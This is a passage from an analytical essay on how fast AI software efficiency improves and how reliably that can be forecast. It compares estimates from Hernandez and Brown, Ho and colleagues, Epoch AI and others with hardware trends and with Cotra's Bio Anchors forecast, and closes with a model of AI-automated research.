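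The practical gain is very small. Leaving out constant factors, the gain for 3SUM is n^2 / n^1.9992, or n^0.0008. For a billion numbers this is a factor of 1.017, which saves less than 2 per cent of the work. Halving the work would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors as "enormous", so the new method would be slower than the old one on any real list. They expect that researchers can improve the exponents.

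The result surprised experts far more than its size would suggest. By contrast, Gaussian elimination's advantage of 21 orders of magnitude over cofactor expansion doesn't surprise anyone who has done the arithmetic.

Researchers had built reductions, which convert one problem into another, mostly to argue that many problems were as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths. Now that these central problems have faster algorithms, the same reductions provide faster algorithms for many others. Earlier proofs that 3SUM requires about n^2 steps applied only to restricted kinds of algorithm, and the new algorithm is not one of those.

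### What building AGI resembles

Building AGI looks most like the determinant example if the baseline is a blind search, such as trying every possible genome. Natural selection avoids nearly all of that work by building on partial successes, and gradient descent avoids still more because it doesn't depend on chance mutations.

AI developers stopped relying on blind search long ago. A company that spends large sums on computation has already chosen a method it can afford, just as the buyers of CPLEX had. Christiano's view that researchers find the huge breakthroughs before a problem becomes important fits the determinant, the search trees and the maximum subarray, where the large savings came before or soon after people became interested in the problem. It fits spin systems less well, because physicists gained seven orders of magnitude in efficiency on simulations they were already running.

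Building AGI also involves many different tasks, which makes a huge overall gain harder. If half of a program's running time goes on something nobody can speed up, making the other half infinitely fast only doubles the program's speed. A gain of 10^20 requires savings in every part of the work that takes up more than one part in 10^20 of the total.

We can put a limit on one of those parts. Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices the ordinary way takes about 10^12 multiplications. The answer has 10^8 entries, so any method that writes them all down needs at least 10^8 steps, and the gain can't exceed about four orders of magnitude. The best known exponent, just under 2.372, would in theory give a speedup of about 300 times, but the methods that achieve it have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson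 know of no working implementation. Faster arithmetic alone can't cut the computation needed to train a given network by twenty orders of magnitude.

Larger savings would have to come from smaller networks or less training, and no limit on those savings is known. Under the Chinchilla rule, training data and the computation for each piece of data both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so total computation grows as the square of that number. For a network with Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, a method whose computation grew only in proportion to the number of parameters could save about fourteen orders of magnitude. Nobody has found such a method, but nobody can rule it out, because proving a lower bound requires an exact statement of the problem, and AGI doesn't have one.

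The closest parallel to AGI may be a problem that went from impossible to possible to solve. In 2008 researchers published a linear programming model with 29 million variables that no existing solver could handle. A year later a solver solved it in 139 days, and a more recent one on a larger machine needed 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues describe the first year's progress as "infinite" and the speed-up since then as 200-fold. They say that the first solution of a hard problem almost always comes from better algorithms, and that both algorithms and hardware then make it steadily faster to solve. If AGI follows that pattern, the decisive software advance could come before anyone has a working system to measure it against.

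The solvers are a better guide than the determinant for a forecast that starts from the neural networks of 2020, because their developers also began with usable methods and had customers who wanted faster ones. Their record suggests gains of one to five orders of magnitude over fifteen to twenty years, though spin systems are a reason to allow for more. The 3SUM result is another reason not to treat that record as a limit, because an AI found an improvement that specialists had sought for decades. Years of failed attempts by people are therefore now weaker evidence that no better method exists.

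## Measuring software gains in neural networks

Cotra's forecast depends on how much computation it takes to train a neural network. Researchers measure how that amount falls either by retraining old and new designs to the same score or by fitting a formula to the published results of many models.

### Retraining old and new designs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained image-recognition networks to measure how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best such network of 2012. Their version of AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the test photographs. For each later design, they multiplied the operations per photograph by the number of training photographs and by the number of passes through them needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet,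 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations.

Small choices in the set-up change the result. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. With a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, the pace was almost the same, and the computation needed halved every 17 months. Translation improved faster. The Transformer of 2017 matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation.

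Retraining can't measure how much computation better software saved in reaching a score for the first time. AlexNet beat every earlier program, and nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it, so the factor of 44 leaves out AlexNet's own advantage. Hernandez and Brown suggest that such unmeasured gains may be a factor of 100 or more. They guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, a 2013 network that learned to play video games, could easily have needed a thousand times AlphaGo's computation to play Go as well.

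### Fitting a curve to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a standard scaling curve for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. To add software progress, the researchers replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow with the year, Y, counted from a reference year, Y0:

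N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

If a is positive, a network of a given size performs like a larger one from an earlier year. If b is positive, a given amount of training text works as well as a larger amount did in an earlier year. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two savings multiply, and the computation needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.6, it would halve every 0.69 years, or a little over eight months.

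The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data as 1.5 to 64 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that a similar fit for image recognition gave a halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. The central estimate is shorter than the 16 months from retraining, but 16 months is within the interval.

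Extending the language-model trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that no gain in their data was even half that large. They also found that larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms for the rest.

The formula has two weaknesses that matter for Steiner's claim. The version the researchers preferred leaves out E, because their data couldn't determine it, so it can't represent a method that stops improving as computation grows. The formula also treats software as equally good at every company in a given year. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who studies AI progress, pointed out that this is false and can bias the result. For example, if the companies with the best software also train the largest models, the fit may attribute software improvements to computation. Epoch AI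 reports that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

### What the two methods leave out

Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs, so their figure leaves out any benefit from better data. The fitted curve includes that benefit but can't separate it from better use of the same data.

Neither method covers post-training, in which developers further train a text-predicting model to follow instructions or solve problems. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. Both methods also miss the benefits of reasoning at run time, which helps models solve mathematics problems or write programs. A test of how well a model predicts an encyclopedia article does not measure those benefits.

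### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates try to include some of these improvements by measuring performance on tasks. The simplest approach is to find later models that match an older one and see how much less computation they used. With few models to compare, the result can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that pace lasted for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one scale to get more comparisons. Epoch AI's main estimate is a 6-fold gain per year, with intervals that run from 2 to 50 across different families of models. Its estimate from direct comparisons is about 10-fold per year.

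*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate software gains. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Suppose time horizons quadruple in a year, and that with fixed software each doubling takes four times more computation. Quadrupling them would then take 16 times more computation. If developers used only four times more, better software must have supplied the other factor of four. With real data, the estimated gain from software was about 3.5 times a year. However, the estimate of how much computation helps came from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

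Epoch AI's 2026 review of this work estimates overall software progress at about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. He also gives a comparison that doesn't depend on a complicated fit. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training computation as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests progress of 2 to 5 times a year.

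Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, so these rates may overstate progress on other tasks. Cotra lowered her assumed rate partly for this reason.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

To find out which inventions were responsible for the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers with one modern component removed at a time. Most components made little difference. When the researchers reversed four well-known refinements made since 2017 together, they found that the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one.

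They then extended their scaling curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that size they could account for a total gain of 3,360 since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year:

- replacing LSTMs with Transformers gave a factor of 352;
- dividing computation better between model size and training text gave 3.7;
- everything else gave 2.6.

The second item is the move to the Chinchilla rule. Under the earlier rule, a developer with ten times as much computation would have made the model about 5.4 times as large and used only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and text would each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the earlier one becomes more wasteful as models grow.

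The advantage of the Transformer over the LSTM also grows with scale. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and an early Transformer imply the following gains:

| Training run for the Transformer (FLOP) | LSTM needs (FLOP) | Software gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^17.1 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 10^19.8 | 60 |
| 10^20 | 10^22.5 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 10^25.1 | 1,300 |
| 10^24 | 10^27.8 | 5,800 |

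Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, their total of 3,360 changed to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP. If the same curves held at any scale, the gain over LSTMs would reach twenty orders of magnitude only for a training run of about 10^73 FLOP, far more than even the estimates for re-running evolution.

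If these results are right, part of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to the passage of time came from larger training runs. The computation used for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, and each increase raised the gain from switching to Transformers, even without new inventions. A reader of one discussion of this work objected that the 2024 data include models of different sizes from the same year, so the fit should be able to separate the effects of time and computation. That is right in principle, but the reader conceded that the two rose together so closely that the results are very noisy.

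In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) divides inventions into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of computation. His team added improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full size. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. He contrasts this with a gain of 10 to 50 times from the Transformer in large training runs. The comparison isn't exact, because one of the three was FlashAttention, which saves time but no FLOP, and the Transformer figure came from published work. His team also tested only one size of model.

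Multi-query attention, one of his examples, fits the lockstep view well. Introduced in 2019, it reduces the memory a Transformer needs to run. It offered little to the small models of the time but became important when models grew large enough to run short of memory.

Josephson also argues that researchers need large machines to discover the most valuable improvements, because these look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, whose report on AI progress starts from the software experts had in 2020, replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest ones. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Both could be right, and the weaker version of the lockstep view allows for that.

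### How much of the gain is better data

Large training runs explain only part of the estimated software gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew 10 times a year, the newer model's software should be about a million times more efficient, but Epoch AI notes that the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

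Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the measured gain to better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text, pay experts to write more, and use strong models to generate examples for weaker ones. But he thinks algorithms, including new ways to train models by trial and error, have contributed more since about 2025.

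Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer training data with those from newer model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a published collection of text to represent that year's methods, then trained new models on different combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, since comparing losses makes little sense when the training text differs. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer designs a gain of 3.7.

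Those two factors multiply to 44, but changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years. So the gains overlap, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined separate improvements. Patel and Han offer several reasons why their rate is below 3 times a year. Their models were too small to benefit from some inventions, and their tests left out text generated by other models. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. In their view, better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits.

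Better data selection can't supply gains indefinitely. Most of the collections in this experiment came from the same archive of web pages, which contains a limited amount of good text. If data drove most of the past gain, future progress depends heavily on whether developers can produce useful new data.

Steven Byrnes, whose estimate of the brain's computation was at the low end, is the most sceptical about gains from algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the tuning that goes with it, have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He puts better data and optimisation for particular machines in separate categories. Optimisation of this kind has a ceiling because no chip can be busy more than 100 per cent of the time.

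Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would multiply to a factor of 16,000, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the difficulty of connecting them cuts the share of their computing power it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If engineers restore the 60 per cent, the company may call that a 1.5-fold software gain, but anyone who multiplies this gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice.

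Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that costs $73 to train. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, it matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He guesses that this observed 600-fold fall consists of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from data. The last three would make a 100-fold software gain in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year.

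Some readers thought he had undercounted. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave a gain of about a factor of two. A member of the Gundlach team replied that the study covered inventions only up to the first half of 2023. Another reader objected to separating data from algorithms, because a better algorithm may be what produces the better data. The distinction matters for explaining the gains but not for Steiner's claim, because reaching AGI with less computation lowers the hardware requirement whether the improvement came from the network or from its training text.

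### Could an older network have matched GPT-2?

Yudkowsky's challenge is to match GPT-2 with about twice its computation, but without the Transformer or any technique invented after 2017. This tests how much computation a single invention can save. Nobody appears to have tried it at full scale, but several comparisons are relevant.

| Comparison | Transformer's software gain |
|---|---|
| Translation, against a system from the year before (Hernandez and Brown) | 9 |
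| Translation, against a system from 2014 (Hernandez and Brown) | 61 |
| Fit to published language models (Ho and colleagues) | 7 (3 to 46) |
| Published results for large training runs (Josephson) | 10 to 50 |
| Curves of Gundlach and colleagues, extended to GPT-2 | about 600 |

The last row uses an estimate of GPT-2's training computation. OpenAI trained the model on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Each chip can perform about 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run took about 10^21 FLOP if the chips averaged 40 per cent of full speed. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 10^23.8 FLOP to match the loss of an early Transformer trained with 10^21 FLOP.

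This extrapolates the LSTM curve almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the figure of 600 is very uncertain. It could be too high because few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues say more careful tuning might narrow the gap. The challenge would also allow designs they didn't test, such as LSTMs with an attention mechanism, which lets a network look back at particular earlier words.

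It could also be too low, because their experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or word fragments). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens in a passage as well as Transformers of the same size did, but predicted later ones less well. GPT-2 also read up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so short passages would hide some of its advantage.

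A newer kind of LSTM, the xLSTM, doesn't have this disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that it reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same training computation, and that its lead grows as passages get longer. The xLSTM doesn't meet the challenge, because it uses techniques invented after 2017. But its results suggest that the old LSTMs fell behind because researchers didn't yet know how to improve them, not because a network that reads text in order must be inefficient.

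Yudkowsky was therefore very probably right that twice the computation would not have been enough. Even the low end of Ho and colleagues' range is above a factor of 3, and the translation results involve no extrapolation to larger models. The Transformer saved more computation within a year or two than Cotra's steady rate allowed, so it is an example of uneven progress. But all these gains are between half an order of magnitude and three orders, far smaller than Steiner's number.

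### Turning rates into years

At a steady rate of g times a year, a gain of 10^20 takes 20 / log10(g) years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to gain 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3 | 175 |
| Patel and Han, data and designs together | 1.57 | 102 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 44-fold in seven years | 1.7 | 85 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large training runs | 2.1 | 62 |
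| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 42 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 20 |

Twenty orders of magnitude would take 66 years at the low end of Epoch AI's range (2 times a year) and 12 years at the high end (50 times a year). The rows don't measure the same thing, since only some include data or post-training.

None of these trends could continue through twenty orders of magnitude, because that would shrink a training run of 10^26 FLOP to a million operations. The table is more useful for shorter periods, such as the next five or ten years.

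Forecasters also cannot use these rates to rule a paradigm shift in or out. The move from LSTMs to Transformers was already such a shift, or close to one, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the total gain to it, measured on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over eleven years makes it look like part of a steady trend. To extend the trend, a forecaster has to assume that inventions of that size will keep arriving, or that existing ones will keep yielding larger gains as training runs grow. Progress would fall below the trend if there were a long gap between inventions, or rise above it if someone found a much better method.

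AGI would also be a new capability, and Hernandez and Brown found that their method does not cover gains in new capabilities. If a new kind of approach reaches AGI first, its advantage over the neural networks of 2020 could be enormous without appearing in any of these figures beforehand.

Byrnes gives the lowest rate in the table but firmly expects a paradigm shift. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the best that a given kind of method can do with the hardware and data they have. He associates this view with Christiano, who suggested in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come near the state of the art in three years. Byrnes makes an exception for switching to a different kind of method, and he expects a switch to a method that needs very little computation to reach AGI. Someone who accepts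 Epoch AI's rate of 10 times a year can just as reasonably expect that no such switch will be necessary, because ordinary progress at that rate would cut the computation required by five orders of magnitude in five years.

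## Checking whether software is harder to forecast than hardware

Extending a rate of software progress over five years makes sense only if such extrapolations have worked before. We can check this by comparing recorded forecasts, for both hardware and software, with what happened.

### Scoring a forecast

The error of a forecast, in orders of magnitude, is log10(actual value / forecast value). If the forecast is a tenfold gain and the actual gain is a thousandfold, the error is two orders of magnitude. A small error in an annual rate compounds, so it grows with the number of years forecast.

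Suppose a forecaster assumed a rate a. Later research shows that the true rate was b up to the date of the forecast, and averaged c over the T years that followed. If all three are in orders of magnitude per year,

error = T × (c − a) = T × (b − a) + T × (c − b)

The term with b − a is the error from measuring the past poorly. The term with c − b is the error from change after the forecast, which may be noise around a steady trend or a break in the trend. We can tell which by comparing the change with how much the rate had varied before. If a halving time had always moved between 12 and 18 months, a new value of 15 months would be noise, while 3 months would be a break.

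Steiner's phrase "much less predictable" could refer to any of these. Better records would fix poor measurement, but nobody can use past data to predict a future break in the trend.

### How forecast errors grow for physical technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be when people extrapolate the cost of a technology. They collected records for 66 technologies, including memory chips, solar panels and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, their basic model is

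y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

This is a random walk with drift, where the drift μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the forecast starts from the new, lower cost. Forecasters more commonly fit a straight line and assume the cost will return to it.

A forecaster who estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead makes an error with variance

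K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from small errors in estimating the drift, which matter more the further ahead one forecasts. For a ten-year forecast from ten years of records, the two terms are equal.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts, starting from each past year and looking up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts. The model fitted well once they allowed a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next. Their records include several breaks in trend, but these were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless.

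The table applies their corrected formula to their estimates for five technologies, with results in orders of magnitude. The typical error is one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within it.

| Technology | Expected fall in cost over 5 years | Typical error | Expected fall over 10 years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| DRAM memory chips | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
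| Hard disks | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Solar panels | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| DNA sequencing | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Computing hardware is therefore fairly predictable, though less so than if it followed Moore's Law exactly. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond could only guess why.

None of the 53 technologies is software. If software improved threefold a year and followed the same relation between speed of improvement and noise, a five-year forecast based on eleven years of records would typically be off by about 1.3 orders of magnitude, four times the error for transistors. This is only a guess, because DNA sequencing is the only technology in the data that improved nearly that fast.

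A proper test would need a yearly record in units that don't change. Farmer and Lafond had trouble with this even for television sets, because the sets got better as well as cheaper. For software, somebody would have to run each year's best methods on the same task until they reached the same score. Chess comes closest to allowing this, because old engines still run.

### Moravec's forecast

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) predicted that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second in 2010. Yudkowsky believes they did so in 2008. If so, the forecast was only two years off, an error of 0.6 orders of magnitude over two decades at the pace assumed in Yudkowsky's dialogue, about three and a half years per order. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of 0.8 orders of magnitude over twenty years.

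The score depends on the price of the machine. Moravec wrote about a $10 million supercomputer and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach the same speed by 2030. Japan's Earth Simulator, which cost far more than $10 million, passed ten trillion operations per second in 2002. Yudkowsky doesn't say what price his date refers to.

People still disagree about what Moravec predicted for AI itself. Yudkowsky reads him as expecting strong AI in about 2010. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) does the same, and adds that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. But in the book, Moravec also writes of human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028, and of robots in half a century that reason far better than people. Christiano's reading, some time between 2010 and 2030, fits those passages better. If Christiano's reading is right, the forecast period has not yet ended.

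On either reading, Moravec's record shows that a good hardware forecast can leave the date of AGI very uncertain. It does not test software forecasting, because he made no separate estimate of software progress. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg also started from the brain's operations per second, and in about 2000 each predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's report is a better test because it has separate terms for hardware and software. In 2025 John Crox published a report card comparing Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander also applies the report card to Cotra's original model.

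| | Cotra's assumption (per year) | Later data (per year) | Error over five years (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in a training run | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 0.6 |
| Software | 1.3 times | 3.0 times | 1.8 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | 2.4 |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were both close. Part of the error of 0.6 arose because companies made each training run longer, which her forecast didn't account for. Her software error was three times as large.

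Nearly all of the error came from poor measurement of the past, rather than from software speeding up after Cotra published. The threefold rate comes from the study by Ho and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023, and most of that period was over before she wrote. In the terms used above, b was already close to c. This is somewhat uncertain because Ho and colleagues fitted a single constant rate to the whole period, which would hide an acceleration after 2020.

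If she had used the yearly gain of about 1.7 times from Hernandez and Brown, her main source, the error would still have been 1.26 orders of magnitude over five years. The other 0.56 arose because she assumed slower progress than they had measured. One of her reasons was that a transformative AI might need separate advances in each of vision, language and movement.

Her other evidence included a 13-month halving time for mixed-integer programming and Christiano's summary of Grace's six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even a forecast based on 13 months would have fallen a full order of magnitude short.

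Alexander thinks the image-recognition test was too easy, and that software improves faster on hard tasks where researchers have not yet found the simple improvements. This is plausible, but Hernandez and Brown found almost the same pace when they set a harder target for image recognition. The difference between recognising images and predicting text may matter more than difficulty.

The size of the error also depends on which later estimate is used. Byrnes's account of the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 implies a gain of 1.9 times a year, which would cut Cotra's five-year error to 0.8 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10 times a year, which also counts post-training, would raise it to 4.4. Six years later, people still disagree about how much software improved, whereas they can look up the result of a hardware forecast.

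This problem remains. Epoch AI's 80 per cent range for current software progress is 2 to 50 times a year, which compounds to between 1.5 and 8.5 orders of magnitude over five years. The equivalent range for transistors, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's figures, is less than one order of magnitude wide. At present, uncertainty about the current rate limits software forecasts more than noise around the trend does.

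Others besides Cotra also expected too little progress in software. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report predictions from XPT, a 2022 tournament of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. For 2024 to 2030, the superforecasters expected software to gain 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the experts expected 0.15 to 0.23. By comparison, a threefold yearly gain is 0.48 orders of magnitude.

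These forecasters also seem to have underestimated growth in spending, which determines how much hardware a developer can use. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 per cent a year and the experts by 6 to 20 per cent, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 per cent. Over five years, growth of 11 per cent multiplies spending by 1.7, and growth of 34 per cent multiplies it by 4.3. The hardware part of an AGI forecast is therefore less reliable than the record for chip prices suggests, because it depends on what companies choose to spend as well as on engineering.

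The error had a large effect on Davidson's model, which originally put AGI at 2043 but gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's figures. Cotra's own model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those now typically forecast. Two years after her report, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out the likely cause. Cotra had entered software progress and chip prices as single numbers, so the model's uncertainty did not account for the chance that either was wrong.

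### Breaks in both trends

Hardware has had breaks too. For about thirty years chip designers relied on Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If engineers make a transistor 1.4 times narrower and lower its voltage by the same factor, its capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4 and it can switch 1.4 times faster. Its power and area both fall by half. The next chip can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 40 per cent faster with the same total power.

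This ended around 2005. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so designers could no longer lower the voltage much. At a fixed voltage, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, and a chip with twice as many gives off twice as much heat. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz but never sold one above 3.8.

In the 1990s clock speeds doubled about every two years. Someone who extended that trend for twenty years from 3.8 gigahertz in 2005 would have expected 3,900 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors now run at about 6, an error of 2.8 orders of magnitude. This severe break in the clock-speed trend came with only a mild one in the price of computation, which kept falling because manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead of faster ones.

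The new chips also changed which software was worth writing. They greatly sped up neural networks, whose arithmetic can run on thousands of processors at once, but did little for programs that have to work one step at a time.

Alexander judges that the break in software progress that Yudkowsky expected had not come by early 2026. Cotra had bet that progress would remain smooth enough to measure in effective compute, and on the whole it did. Alexander finds only two kinks in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, before Cotra's forecast, so she had already taken that into account. The length of task that models can complete began growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Cotra did not forecast task length, and Alexander thinks the effect was too small to explain much of her error.

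This counts against Steiner's suggestion that software is much less predictable, but not very strongly, because five years is a short time to wait for a rare event. Cotra published only three years after the Transformer appeared, and critics who regard reasoning models as a paradigm shift would say the event did occur. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come earlier than Cotra expected whatever method produced it, because people would find a new method if the existing one was too slow, and he now looks closer to right about the date than about the method.

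### When AI does the research

Every rate of software progress measured so far comes from a period when people did most of the research and the number of researchers grew by a modest percentage each year. If AI systems take over the research, the number of researchers can grow as fast as the software improves, so past rates may be a poor guide to future ones.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which hardware stays fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same machines can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three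 papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

The dividing line is whether each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. Forethought expresses this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes 30 days:

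| r | Length of the first five doublings (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | about 73 |

With r = 3, doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into about 81 days, including the 66 that make up Steiner's twenty orders of magnitude. That can't happen, so r has to fall as software approaches its limits, but nobody knows when it would start to fall.

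Estimates of r from past research vary widely. Forethought cites Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for chess engines, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The image-recognition estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress. After allowing for post-training and new capabilities, Forethought puts r for AI software at 1 to 4.

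An important objection is that researchers made all this progress while their supply of computation was growing. They used it to run more and larger experiments, and each increase in scale may have made new, easy improvements possible. With fixed hardware, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computer time. Training each new generation of models also takes months.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, developers could make each run three times shorter and still make the model ten times larger in effective terms. AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation.

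The GPT-4 example is weaker than it looks because predicting how a known method will behave at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether an untried one will work at that scale. Josephson argued that the most valuable inventions look useless in small tests. Forethought gives the objection some weight and lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. A forecaster who accepts that range can't tell whether progress would speed up or slow down after AI took over the research.

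How well AI can choose experiments is therefore an important unknown, and researchers have begun to measure it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training text from a large pool. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, an advanced AI chip. The study also recruited 24 human experts. At least two of them tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

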